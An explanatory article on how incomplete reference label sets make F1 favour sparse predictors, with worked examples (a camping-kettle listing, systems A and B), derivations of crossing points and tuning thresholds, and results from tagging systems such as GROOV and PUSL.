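# Incomplete reference labels and how they let sparse predictors inflate F1 scores

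## What is an incomplete reference set, and which labels does it leave out?

Many machine learning systems assign labels, such as categories for encyclopedia articles, search phrases for products, or names for the objects in a photograph. Researchers score such a system by comparing its output with a *reference set*, the list of labels they treat as correct. A reference set is incomplete when it leaves out correct labels. If a system outputs one of these missing labels, the scorer counts a right answer as a mistake. This happens more often to systems that output more labels, so F1, the usual summary score, can rank a less useful system higher. The problem occurs in product search, image datasets, collections of facts about the entities in a document (DocRED, for example), and records of code review comments.

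Five search phrases might fit a shopping-site listing for a blue enamel camping kettle: "camping kettle", "enamel kettle", "blue kettle", "campfire kettle" and "outdoor tea kettle". If buyers have clicked on the listing only after typing "camping kettle" or "enamel kettle", the reference set holds just those two phrases. Against this set, a system that outputs only "camping kettle" gets an F1 of 0.67, while a system that outputs all five correct phrases gets 0.57.

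### Precision, recall and F1

Call an output a hit if it appears in the reference set. *Precision* is the number of hits divided by the number of outputs. *Recall* is the number of hits divided by the number of reference labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2/(1/precision + 1/recall), which stays low if either of them is low. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, also write it in terms of counts, as 2tp/(2tp + fp + fn), where tp is the number of hits, fp the number of outputs outside the reference set and fn the number of reference labels the system missed. Since tp + fp is just the number of outputs, and tp + fn the number of reference labels, this comes to

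F1 = 2 · hits / (outputs + reference labels).

Here are both kettle outputs, scored against the two recorded phrases and then against all five valid ones.

| Output | Reference set | Hits | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase | Two recorded phrases | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Five phrases | Two recorded phrases | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| One phrase | All five valid phrases | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
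| Five phrases | All five valid phrases | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The *observed score* is the score against the incomplete set, and the *true score* is what the score would be against a complete set. The five-phrase output loses precision because three correct phrases count as errors. The one-phrase output gains recall because its phrase is half of a two-phrase list but would be only a fifth of a five-phrase list.

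A real test has thousands of inputs, and Lipton and colleagues describe three ways to combine the results into one F1 score. *Pooled* F1 ("micro" in the literature) adds up the hits, outputs and reference labels across all the listings and applies the formula once. *Per-input* F1 averages the scores of the individual listings. *Per-label* F1 ("macro") scores each phrase across all the listings where it could apply, then averages those scores.

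The choice of average changes the score. Suppose the test also contains a popular phone with eight recorded phrases, and the system that gave five phrases for the kettle gives eight for the phone, six of them hits. Its F1 on the phone is 0.75. The per-input average over both listings is 0.66, while the pooled score is 2 · 8/(13 + 10), or 0.70, because the phone contributes more phrases. In the per-label average, a phrase missing from the reference set, such as "blue kettle", scores zero if a system outputs it even once. Lipton and colleagues show that common labels dominate the pooled score and rare labels carry disproportionate weight in the per-label one. Missing labels therefore distort a per-input average more than a pooled score if they belong mostly to obscure items, and they distort the per-label average if they are mostly rare labels.

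### Labelled share, and two ways of leaving labels out

The kettle's reference set holds two of five correct phrases, or 0.4 of them. This fraction is the *labelled share*, c. Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of methods for data in which only some of the correct cases carry a mark, call it the label frequency and define it as

c = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1),

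where y = 1 means that the label really is correct and s = 1 means that somebody recorded it.

Their setting assumes that every recorded label is correct, so the only errors are missing labels. Some recorded labels are wrong in practice, but missing ones are the larger concern. The assumption seems about right for Wikipedia. Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues (2022), in *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification*, point out that people assigned the categories to each article, but nobody has checked an article against all of the roughly 500,000 categories. At one second per category, a single article would take almost six days. Click data is somewhat noisier. At eBay, Dey, Wu and Li (2025), in *To Judge or not to Judge*, kept a pair of item and search phrase only if buyers had seen it at least 30 times and clicked at least a tenth of the time, to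 remove noise such as one click in a thousand views.

You can't tell from the labelled share which labels are missing. Under *random omission*, every correct label has the same chance of being left out, so the recorded labels are a fair sample of the correct ones. Bekker and Davis call this "selected completely at random". Under *selective omission*, the chance depends on the item or the label. They call this "selected at random", a confusing name because the chance isn't uniform. In their examples, whether a sick person is diagnosed depends on the severity of the symptoms and the person's socioeconomic status, and whether someone clicks on an ad depends on its position on the page.

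Suppose that half of all correct labels belong to popular items and half to obscure ones, and that annotators record 60% of the popular items' labels and 20% of the obscure items' labels. The labelled share, c, is 0.4, the same as if they had recorded 40% of each group's labels. But only a quarter of the recorded labels belong to obscure items. By the general rule in Bekker and Davis, a group's share of the recorded labels equals its true share multiplied by e/c, where e is the chance that a correct label in that group is recorded. For the obscure items, that is 50% × 0.2/0.4 = 25%.

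A *sparse predictor* outputs few labels per input, and a *prolific predictor* outputs many. Zhang, Uçar and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Prolific*, call sparse models "lazy". They also argue that missing labels help produce such models, because a text generator trained on short label lists learns to stop early.

### Why labels go missing

Reference sets are incomplete partly because annotators with thousands of possible labels don't check each one. Schultheis, Qaraei and colleagues (2020) say in *Unbiased Loss Functions for Extreme Classification With Missing Labels* that the annotator looks at the item and writes down whatever fitting labels come to mind. If asked about each remaining label, the same person would probably accept some of them.

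Annotators are more likely to forget some relevant labels than others. Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues give the example of the Wikipedia category "Italy", which editors are unlikely to forget for an article with "Italy" in its title, but more likely to forget for an article that concerns Italy without naming it in the title. One label can also remind an editor of another. For example, an editor who has just tagged a country as a member state of the European Union may then think of the United Nations.

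Rare labels seem to go missing more often than common ones. The 2020 paper illustrates this with films. Many people who would have liked an independent film never saw it, so the data doesn't record their approval, and far fewer people have missed a blockbuster they would have liked. Earlier researchers estimated the pattern from Wikipedia's category tree by assuming that an article in a narrow category also belongs in every broader category above it. When Schultheis and colleagues repeated the exercise for the 2022 paper, they found the same trend on average, but individual categories varied so widely around it that the trend is a poor guide to any particular label.

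Missing labels are easier to check in photographs, because annotators can go back and look. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every visible object in four standard image datasets, with repeated passes in which each annotator saw the earlier marks and added what was missing. The count of objects rose by 40% on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and by 60% on KITTI, a collection of street scenes, but by only 8.6% on Pascal VOC and 5.1% on Cityscapes. The omissions were selective, since most of the added objects were small, partly hidden or tightly packed. The team counted 16,219 missing boxes on COCO and 22,710 on KITTI. When they kept only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the annotators largely agreed, 2,685 were left on COCO and 961 on KITTI. Some of KITTI's gap comes from a labelling convention, since its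 makers had marked off "don't care" regions and the new annotators labelled those too.

Less popular items are also likely to be missing labels. Buyers and volunteer editors choose the items that interest them, so popular items get more labels. Zhang and colleagues call this self-selection bias. They suggest that Barack Obama's Wikipedia page probably gets more revisions and a fuller set of tags than the page of the much less known Andrew Dunlop, and that a Beyoncé track gets more genre and mood tags than a track by an obscure musician. These are illustrations rather than measurements. They also expect the problem to be milder on shared pages, where each editor builds on earlier edits, than on shopping sites, where each buyer clicks independently.

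*GraphEx* (Mishra, Dey and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96% of eBay items have no clicks, and that 90% of the items with clicks got them through a single search phrase. Sellers, however, expect around 20 to 30 suggested phrases per item. An item without clicks has no recorded phrase, so a test set built from clicks leaves it out.

Those missing clicks don't show that buyers rejected an item, because buyers can only click on what the search engine shows. Dey and colleagues explain that eBay ranks items partly by past clicks. An unpopular item therefore appears far down the page, where few people see it, and it collects no clicks that could raise its rank. Zhang and colleagues describe the same loop and add that a model trained on such data may amplify it.

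Advertising data at eBay has a further filter. Sellers bid on phrases, but the search system applies its own test of whether an item fits a phrase before it shows the ad. Only pairs that pass this test can gain views and clicks. If the test wrongly rejects a good phrase, the phrase never enters the log or becomes a reference label. Dey and colleagues call this "middleman bias". A model that eBay trained on clicks failed its offline checks, and the team traced the failure to the absence of pairs that the search system had rejected.

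Yahoo R3, a dataset of user ratings, shows how to collect labels without an algorithm choosing which items users see. Its training part has over 300,000 ratings of items that users picked from a list an algorithm had offered them. For the test part, 5,400 users each rated ten items chosen at random, so which ratings are missing depends on chance. Few datasets include ratings collected this way.

### Few labels, or few recorded labels?

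Bekker and Davis note that a label may be missing either because it is wrong for the item or because it is right and nobody recorded it. The number of labels on an item is ambiguous in the same way. A listing with one recorded phrase may have had only one visitor, or it may be something everybody searches for in the same words. If only one phrase is right for the listing, low precision is the right score for a system that outputs five.

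Most public datasets offer no way to tell these apart, because their makers keep each distinct label once and discard how often it occurred. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Penn State and eBay, had a dataset that keeps the counts. It is called Ads-XMC, and it pairs eBay items with the search phrases through which buyers reached them. They split the items at five interactions and at five distinct phrases:

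- Items with few interactions and few phrases make up 73.7% of the data.
- Popular items with few phrases make up 15.2%.
- Popular items with many phrases make up the remaining 11%.

A fourth group, with few interactions and many phrases, is empty by construction, because an item can't have more distinct phrases than interactions. Altogether 89% of the items have fewer than five recorded phrases, and only about one in six of those ever had as many as five interactions. For the rest, the short list could hardly have come out any longer. (The paper also uses "narrow" in another sense, for test items with no more than twice the average number of phrases, which on Ads-XMC means six.)

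The five-interaction line separates the two kinds of item only roughly. Suppose an item has two valid phrases and buyers use each half the time. One click always leaves a phrase unrecorded, but five independent clicks do so only one time in sixteen. So a popular item with one recorded phrase probably has no second common phrase, though it may well have an uncommon one. If buyers use the second phrase a tenth of the time, five clicks miss it in 59% of cases. These figures also assume that clicks are independent, which they aren't on eBay, because past clicks affect where an item appears.

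For datasets without interaction counts, Zhang and colleagues instead use the coefficient of variation, which is the spread in the number of labels per item relative to the average. (The paper's formula inverts this ratio, but the text makes the intent clear.) By this measure, Ads-XMC is the most uneven of the datasets they compare. However, unevenness doesn't show that labels are missing. Some items have more correct labels than others, so a perfectly annotated dataset could also score high.

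For a more direct check, Zhang and colleagues had one person exhaustively annotate listings from each group, then compared the average number of distinct phrases with the number on record.

| Group of items | Share of the data | Phrases on record | Phrases from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few interactions, few phrases | 73.7% | 1 | 3.3 |
| Popular, few phrases | 15.2% | 1 | 1.8 |
| Popular, many phrases | 11% | 83 | 6.7 |

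If all of the person's phrases were valid, the labelled share for rarely visited items is at most about 30%. It could be lower, since the person may have missed some phrases too. For popular items with few phrases, the same calculation gives at most 56%. One would expect this gap if short lists were mostly due to missing labels for obscure items and to the items themselves for popular ones. Zhang and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about the popular group. They call it inherently narrow in one place and say in another that the annotator struggled with it, though both could be true.

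The test was small, with a single annotator, and the paper does not clearly state how many listings that person worked through. The comparison also counts phrases without establishing that buyers would type them. I would put some weight on the direction of the result but very little on the exact figures.

Replacing clicks with a diligent expert would improve the reference list for obscure items but make it much worse for the best-covered ones. For popular items with many phrases, thousands of buyers had left an average of 83 phrases per item on record. The careful annotator managed 6.7, typically tiring after about ten and starting to repeat phrases. Even if all of the annotator's phrases were among the 83, a reference set from this one person would lack more than 90% of the recorded phrases, which would lower the measured precision of a predictor that outputs many phrases.

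Using more annotators and more passes leaves fewer objects unlabelled. After KITTI was re-annotated, Penquitt and colleagues had experts search a random sample of 600 images for anything still unlabelled. The original annotations had missed 41.5% of the visible objects, and the new ones missed 11.6%.

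## How do missing labels change F1, and when does the sparser system win?

If annotators miss correct labels at random, every system's F1 falls, but a prolific predictor usually loses a larger fraction of its score than a sparse one. A sparse system can therefore overtake a prolific one that would beat it on a complete reference set. A few counts determine how many labels must be missing before this happens.

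### Observed F1 under random omission

Suppose a test has P truly correct labels in total, and a system produces n outputs, of which t are correct. Against a complete reference set, all t correct outputs are hits, so

true F1 = 2t / (n + P).

Now suppose annotators record each correct label with the same probability c, the labelled share. The reference set then holds about cP labels. The system's correct outputs are t of the P correct labels, so about ct of them are in the reference set. The number of outputs is still n. This gives

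observed F1 = 2ct / (n + cP).

Random omission multiplies both the hits and the reference labels by c, so recall stays at ct/(cP) = t/P. It doesn't change the number of outputs, so precision drops from t/n to ct/n.

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, describe the same asymmetry. If the labelled cases are a fair sample of the correct ones, a researcher can estimate recall from them directly. Estimating precision also requires knowing what share of the unlabelled cases are correct.

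Luo, Poursafaei and Liu (2023), in *Towards Improved Illicit Node Detection with Positive-Unlabelled Learning*, show the effect on data from the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. They took 1,165 addresses labelled "illicit" and an equal number of unlabelled addresses, which they treated as normal. They then relabelled a random subset of the illicit addresses as normal and trained two standard classifiers on the altered data. Measured precision and F1 were below their true values, while recall barely differed. They take this as support for assuming that labels on Ethereum are missing at random. The experiment confirms the arithmetic, but that conclusion seems too strong, because they chose which labels to hide at random and so didn't test how labels go missing in real records.

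The formula gives the expected F1 score for pooled totals. If annotators record exactly r of the P labels, and every choice of r labels is equally likely, then the expected number of hits is rt/P and the denominator is n + r, so the expected score equals the formula's value with c = r/P. Actual scores vary around this value, slightly in a test with thousands of labels and widely on a single listing.

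F1 averaged per input can differ from pooled F1. Suppose many listings have one correct phrase each, half of those phrases are unrecorded, and a system always outputs the right phrase. Its pooled F1 is 2 · 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. Its per-input average is 0.5 if listings without a recorded phrase score zero. If the test excludes those listings, as a test built from clicks does, both scores are 1.

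### Where the ranking flips

Suppose a test has 100 correct labels. System A, a sparse predictor, outputs 20 labels, 18 of them correct. System B, a prolific predictor, outputs 100 labels, 50 of them correct. When the reference includes all 100 correct labels, A's F1 is 36/120, or 0.30, and B's is 100/200, or 0.50.

With a labelled share of 0.2, the reference set holds 20 labels. A has 3.6 hits on average and B has 10. A's observed F1 is 7.2/40, or 0.18, and B's is 20/120, or 0.167. A now ranks first, although B found almost three times as many correct labels.

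| Labelled share, c | Observed F1 of A (sparse) | Observed F1 of B (prolific) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.257 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 0.120 | 0.091 |
| 0.05 | 0.072 | 0.048 |

To find the crossing point for any two systems, write n1 and t1 for the sparse system's outputs and correct outputs, and n2 and t2 for the prolific system's. Their observed scores are equal when

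t1 / (n1 + cP) = t2 / (n2 + cP).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in cP gives

cP = (t1·n2 − t2·n1) / (t2 − t1).

For A and B this is (18 · 100 − 50 · 20)/(50 − 18) = 800/32 = 25. Since P is 100, the ranking flips at c = 0.25. Because cP is the size of the reference set, these two systems would swap places at 25 reference labels whether the true total was 100 or 1,000.

Some pairs of systems have no crossing point. If the prolific system finds more correct labels and is at least as precise, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the prolific system wins at every labelled share. If the sparse system finds at least as many correct labels with fewer outputs, it is the better system and wins at every labelled share. The ranking flips only when the sparse system is more precise, the prolific system finds more correct labels, and the prolific system would win on complete labels.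 So under random omission, having fewer outputs is not enough to win. A system with 20 outputs and 10 correct ones has the same precision as B, but at c = 0.2 it scores 0.10 against B's 0.167.

Two systems with equal numbers of outputs never cross either, since the one with more correct outputs leads at every c.

The condition under which extra outputs raise F1 also explains the flip. Suppose B's outputs are A's 20 plus 80 more, of which 32 are correct. A's F1 is 2H/D, where H is its number of hits and D is its number of outputs plus the number of reference labels. Adding k outputs with j hits among them changes F1 to 2(H + j)/(D + k), which is higher exactly when j/k is greater than H/D. So B scores higher than A only if the precision of its extra outputs, j/k, is more than half of A's F1.

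On complete labels, B's 80 extra outputs have a precision of 0.40. They raise F1 a lot because this is well above 0.15, which is half of A's F1. At c = 0.2, their observed precision is 0.08 and half of A's F1 is 0.09, so the same outputs lower F1. They now fall below the threshold because the missing labels cut their precision to a fifth of its true value but cut A's F1 only to three fifths.

The same rule explains why labelling only the items on which two classifiers disagree isn't enough to determine which has the higher F1, a problem Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) discuss in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*. Those labels are enough to determine which has the higher accuracy, because items on which the classifiers agree add equally to both accuracy scores.

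In their example there are ten items, four of them truly positive. The sparser classifier marks three items as positive. The other marks the same three plus three more, and one of those three extra items really is positive. The remaining three positives could be anywhere among the items on which the classifiers agree:

- If both classifiers missed them, the sparser one scores 0 and the more prolific one 0.20.
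- If both classifiers found them, the sparser one scores 0.86 and the more prolific one 0.80.

The extra outputs have a precision of one third in both cases. That raises an F1 of zero but lowers an F1 of 0.86, because one third is less than half of 0.86 (0.43). Even though the researcher knows the number of positives, which system wins depends on labels they have not collected.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues then examined 3,200 pairs of real classifiers, grouped into 36 test settings with 500 items each. In the 28 held-out settings, an average of 20.5% of pairs were still undecided after the disagreements had been labeled, meaning that either classifier could turn out at least 0.01 ahead. Knowing the exact number of positives reduced this to 10.5%. The ambiguity depended on the difference in output counts and on how freely the unknown positives could be distributed. All 58 pairs with equal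 output counts had a settled ranking. The paper treats unchecked labels as unknown, whereas a benchmark with an incomplete reference set counts them as wrong and so always produces a winner, even when the labels can't support one.

### Missing labels put more weight on precision

F1 treats precision and recall evenly. F-beta is a general version with a setting, β, for how much recall matters:

F-beta = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall).

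Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace it to a 1979 textbook by the information scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen, who had in mind a user who attaches β times as much importance to recall as to precision. With β = 1 it is ordinary F1. Substituting t/n for precision and t/P for recall gives

F-beta = (1 + β²)t / (n + β²P).

The denominator looks like that of the observed F1, with β² in the place of c. Setting β = √c makes them identical, and then

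observed F1 = 2c/(1 + c) · F-beta, with β = √c.

The F-beta on the right uses true precision and true recall. The factor in front depends only on the labelled share, so it is the same for every system in the test. Ranking systems by F1 on a randomly incomplete reference set is therefore the same as ranking them by F-beta on a complete one, with β = √c. (In principle a researcher who knows c can reverse this by choosing a larger β.)

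At c = 0.2, β is about 0.45, so the benchmark ranks the systems as if recall mattered less than half as much as precision, a weighting that nobody running it chose. A's F-beta is 0.54. B's is 0.50, as it would be for any β, because its precision and recall are both 0.50. Multiplying both scores by 2c/(1 + c), which is one third, gives the observed F1 scores of 0.18 and 0.167.

That factor is also the highest expected score a system can reach under random omission, because a perfect system has an F-beta of 1. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) arrives at the same expression while studying how to score text descriptions of what a single unit in a neural network responds to. To test whether a scoring method detects descriptions that are too narrow, they take a perfect description and delete half of its labels at random. F1 falls from 1 to two thirds, as 2c/(1 +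 c) predicts for c = 0.5. In their simulations, the fall stayed at about a third whether the concept applied to half of the inputs or to one in 10,000. Their test removes labels from the prediction instead of the reference, so recall drops and precision stays the same. The formula still applies because swapping the two lists does not change F1.

Christen and colleagues rewrite F1 as a weighted arithmetic mean of precision and recall. The weight on recall is the number of reference labels divided by the total number of reference labels and outputs, or cP/(n + cP) in the notation used here. For B, this weight falls from 100/200, or one half, with complete labels to 20/120, or one sixth, at c = 0.2, so B's main advantage, its recall of 0.50, then has little effect on its F1.

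The weight on A's recall falls from five sixths to one half, which helps A because its recall is poor. Christen and colleagues point out that the weights depend on each system's own results, so F1 doesn't apply the same average to every system. The weighted average is therefore useful for seeing what happens to one system, but β is the better guide to rankings.

As c approaches 0, so does β, and the ranking comes to depend only on precision. The observed F1 divided by 2c is t/(n + cP), which tends to t/n, the precision. In the table, A's score at c = 0.05 is about 1.5 times B's, and the ratio approaches 0.90/0.50 = 1.8 as c falls further.

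Very sparse systems approach the limit slowly, because their sparsity helps only when the reference set is much smaller than their output (cP is small compared with n). A system that outputs a single correct label has perfect precision, but at c = 0.05 there are still five reference labels, so its F1 is only 0.017, compared with 0.072 for A.

### Tuning on incomplete labels makes a system sparser

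A and B could be two unrelated systems or one model at two settings. Many models assign each candidate label a probability and output the candidates above a threshold. Developers choose this threshold by trying different values and keeping the one with the best F1. If the reference set is incomplete, they will tend to pick too high a threshold.

Lipton and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are *calibrated*, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best achievable F1. Calibrated means that, for example, 30% of all candidates with probability 0.3 are correct.

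Let F be the best F1 that any choice of outputs can reach, calculated from expected counts. The choice that reaches it includes every candidate whose probability of being a hit is above F/2 and none whose probability is below it. This follows from the rule for extra outputs. A candidate with probability s adds one output and, on average, s hits, so as a batch of one it has an expected precision of s. If the best choice left out a candidate with s above F/2, adding it would raise F1 above F, which is impossible. If the best choice included a candidate with s below F/2, removing it would also raise F1 above F, because (H − s)/(D − 1) is greater than H/D whenever s is less than H/D. Including or leaving out a candidate at exactly F/2 doesn't change F1.

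The threshold is half the best achievable F1, so it is never above 0.5. It depends on the other candidates. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a candidate with probability 0.1 is worth outputting if every other candidate is less likely. If there are instead many other candidates with probability 0.5, the best F1 is close to two thirds, so the threshold is about one third and the same candidate should be left out.

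What happens to this threshold when labels are missing? Under random omission, as Bekker and Davis note, a candidate with probability s of being correct has probability cs of being in the reference set. The order of the candidates stays the same, and only the cut-off can move. By the theorem, the best choice on incomplete labels is to output a candidate when cs is at least half of the best observed F1. In terms of the true probability, the condition is

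s ≥ best observed F1 / 2c.

Let N be the number of outputs and T the expected number of correct ones. The observed F1 is 2cT/(N + cP), so the threshold on the right is the largest value of T/(N + cP) over all choices of outputs. For any fixed choice with some correct outputs, this ratio rises as c falls, so the largest value rises too. The best threshold on the true probability therefore rises as the labelled share falls, and a model tuned on sparser records outputs the same number of labels or fewer.

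A and B fit this pattern. Suppose a model has 20 candidates with probability 0.9, 80 with probability 0.4, and thousands with probability around 0.01. Outputting the first 20 gives A's counts, and adding the next 80 gives B's. On complete labels the best F1 is 0.50, so the threshold is 0.25 and the model should behave like B. At c = 0.25 the threshold reaches 0.40, and B's extra outputs no longer raise measured F1. At c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.18/0.4, or 0.45, so the developers end up with A. At c = 0.05 it is 0.72.

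The developers may not notice that the model has dropped 80 of its 100 outputs, because the threshold can look more permissive. If they trained the model on the same kind of incomplete records, its probabilities will estimate cs, and on that scale the best threshold falls from 0.25 with complete labels to 0.09 at c = 0.2.

Tuning on incomplete labels favours sparse output only if the model can tell likelier candidates from less likely ones. Lipton and colleagues show that if a model gives every candidate the same calibrated probability, outputting all of them maximises expected F1. Missing labels multiply all those probabilities by c, which leaves them equal, so the best choice is still to output everything.

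Missing labels move the best threshold for other metrics too, not just F1. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), which covers missing labels as a special case of wrong ones, concludes that a classifier that is optimal on contaminated labels is not optimal on clean ones, except in special cases. One exception is the balanced error, which averages the error rates on positive and negative cases. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the negative result to errors whose frequency varies from case to case, and finds that only a threshold of one half stays the same. But that paper deals with labels that flip in both directions. Missing labels only turn positives into negatives, which moves even a threshold of one half, to c/2 on the recorded scale.

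In *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019) work through a case in which the scores of positive and negative examples follow known, overlapping bell curves. A tenth of the examples carry a positive label, and a quarter of those labels are wrong. F1 peaks at different thresholds on the true and recorded labels, which Ramola and colleagues call a problem for benchmarking. Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of how closely predictions track the true classes, each have the same best threshold on both sets of labels. If the omissions are random, developers can tune on either measure without knowing how many labels are missing, though the resulting threshold may not be the best one for true F1.

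### A better rank is not the same as a higher score

A system has *relative inflation* if it ranks higher than it would on complete labels, and *absolute inflation* if its observed score is higher than its true score. At c = 0.2, System A has only relative inflation, since it beats B but its score has fallen from 0.30 to 0.18.

Random omission can't cause absolute inflation, apart from luck in which labels go missing. For a system with at least one correct output, dividing the observed F1 by the true F1 gives

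c(n + P) / (n + cP).

The ratio of observed to true F1 has numerator cn + cP and denominator n + cP. Since c is at most 1, the numerator is never larger than the denominator, so the observed F1 is never above the true F1. Relative inflation arises because the ratio is close to 1 when n is small compared with cP and falls towards c as n grows. At c = 0.2, A keeps 60% of its true score and B keeps 33%.

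Absolute inflation needs selective omission, or luck. Let h be the labelled share among one system's correct outputs, which may differ from the labelled share among all correct labels. The system then has ht hits, and its observed F1 is 2ht/(n + cP). This is higher than the true F1, 2t/(n + P), exactly when

h > (n + cP) / (n + P).

For A at c = 0.2, the right-hand side is 40/120, or one third. So A's observed F1 exceeds its true F1 if annotators recorded more than a third of its correct outputs, compared with the fifth they recorded of all correct labels. If they recorded half of A's correct outputs, A has 9 hits and an observed F1 of 18/40, or 0.45, against a true F1 of 0.30.

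For B the bar is 120/200, or 0.6. Exceeding it would take more than 30 hits, but the reference set has only 20 labels, so B's score can't be inflated in the absolute sense at this labelled share. Even if B found all 20 reference labels, it would score 40/120, or 0.33, against a true F1 of 0.50.

Selective omission can also change the ranking in a milder case. Suppose 60% of popular items' labels and 20% of obscure items' labels are on record, as in the earlier split, and each group has 50 correct labels. The reference set then holds 40 labels, so c is 0.4. With random omission at this labelled share, B would score 0.29 and A would score 0.24. But if all of A's correct outputs are for popular items and B's are evenly divided between the groups, A has 10.8 hits and scores 21.6/60, or 0.36, while B has 20 hits and still scores 0.29. A now outscores B even though the labelled share is well above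 the crossing point of 0.25, and A's observed score is higher than its true score.

A sparse predictor trained on the same kind of records will often be in A's position, because it outputs only the labels it gives the highest probabilities, and those are probably the ones annotators tend to write down. Selective omission can also lower a sparse system's score. If all 18 of A's correct outputs were obscure items, A would have 3.6 hits and an F1 of 0.12, half of what it would get under random omission.

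The system that output only "camping kettle" shows absolute inflation, since its observed F1 is 0.67 and its true F1 is 0.33. Its single output happened to be on record, so h was 1, above the bar of (1 + 2)/(1 + 5) = 0.5. If chance alone had decided which two of the five correct phrases buyers left on record, "camping kettle" would have had a 2-in-5 chance of being among them. The expected observed F1 would then have been 0.27, slightly below the true 0.33.

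## Has a sparse system been seen to win on F1?

A sparse system has won on F1 in at least one published test. Zhang and colleagues compared four label generators on three datasets, splitting each test set into inputs with few reference labels and inputs with many. The system with the shortest output had the highest F1 by a wide margin on one of the six resulting test sets, Amazon products with few labels, but did not come first on the other five. It is hard to tell whether missing labels caused that win, because nobody checked the outputs for those products by hand.

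### The four systems

The systems do open-vocabulary tagging, which means that they write labels out as text instead of choosing from a fixed list. They can therefore produce labels that never occurred in training, which is useful on a shopping site where buyers keep typing new phrases. All four start from the same mid-sized language model, T5-base, with the same training settings. They differ in how they learn from label lists and in what ends their output:

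- One2Seq, which Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, introduced, learns to write all of an input's labels as one sequence that ends in a stop token. It decides for itself how many labels to write.
- GROOV is a version of One2Seq whose training ignores the order of the labels.
- One2One learns from one label at a time. To get several labels, a search procedure keeps the k likeliest phrases. One2One always fills this quota, even if it has to use poor phrases.
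- PUSL (positive-unlabeled sequence learning) is Zhang and colleagues' own system. It learns from label sequences but has no stop token, so it keeps writing until the program cuts it off after k labels. It sometimes repeats itself, which can leave fewer than k distinct labels.

### How short lists teach a model to stop

After each label, One2Seq and GROOV estimate whether another label or the stop token comes next. The camping kettle's record has two phrases and omits three other correct ones, so training on it teaches the models to stop after the second. If most training lists have only one phrase, stopping is the most likely continuation after one phrase, and a model that always takes the most likely continuation will nearly always stop there. This would explain why GROOV averages 1.03 phrases on the eBay data when the training lists average 3.09. Most of those lists are short, but a minority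 of long ones raises the average.

The tendency to stop early seems hard to undo. Zhang and colleagues gave a trained One2Seq model extra training on longer lists, and its output fell from 2.10 distinct phrases to 1.87 or 1.77, depending on where the lists came from. They suspect the extra data was too small to reverse what the model had already learned. PUSL, which had not learned to stop early, went from 3.31 phrases to 4.27 after similar training.

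Early stopping can't fully explain GROOV's short output, though. On the Amazon data, One2Seq and GROOV were trained on the same label lists, which averaged only five labels. One2Seq still produced 8.83 labels when asked for 10, despite having a stop token, while GROOV produced 2.99. GROOV isn't always sparse either. In a case study from *DiVa* (2023), a paper on tagging songs, it produced many labels, most of them bad.

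### What the scores were

EURLex-4.3k contains European Union laws with about 16 subject labels each, and AmazonCat contains Amazon products with about five categories each. The third dataset, Ads-XMC, is the eBay data. Zhang and colleagues reshuffled each dataset and split the test inputs into few-label and many-label groups at roughly twice the average number of labels (30 for EURLex, 10 for AmazonCat and 6 for Ads-XMC). The few-label groups therefore include inputs with a typical number of labels. In AmazonCat, the few-label products have 5.5 reference labels on average, slightly more than the products in the training data.

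They scored the systems with F1@O, which Yuan and colleagues had proposed so that a perfect system could always score 1. It ignores any outputs after the first O, where O is the number of reference labels for that input. This partly protects systems that produce many outputs, but a sparse system can still gain by producing fewer than O. With two recorded phrases for the kettle, "camping kettle" alone scores 0.67, and adding the correct but unrecorded "blue kettle" lowers the score to 0.50.

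The table gives F1@O on a scale of 0 to 100. The output counts come from systems asked for 30, 10 and 6 labels on the three datasets. PUSL is the version without extra training.

| Test set | Reference labels | GROOV's outputs | PUSL's outputs | GROOV | One2Seq | One2One | PUSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURLex, few | 14.0 | 7.56 | 22.02 | 36.94 | 57.77 | 36.68 | 58.81 |
| EURLex, many | 37.5 | 17.33 | 28.78 | 43.06 | 74.40 | 14.23 | 80.28 |
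| AmazonCat, few | 5.5 | 2.99 | 9.49 | 62.54 | 37.50 | 48.06 | 47.12 |
| AmazonCat, many | 14.5 | 3.62 | 9.97 | 35.92 | 55.58 | 52.64 | 61.64 |
| Ads-XMC, few | 3.2 | 1.03 | 3.31 | 28.95 | 31.26 | 35.15 | 38.54 |
| Ads-XMC, many | 16.9 | 1.07 | 3.23 | 12.56 | 20.44 | 34.37 | 27.94 |

GROOV led by more than 14 points on the AmazonCat products with few labels and came last on those with many. It predicted three or four labels per product in both groups, but the reference lists in the second group were almost three times as long, so GROOV's recall was much lower there. We would expect this reversal from a sparse system. However, the two groups contain different products, so we can't infer from the reversal how GROOV would have scored on the first group with complete reference lists.

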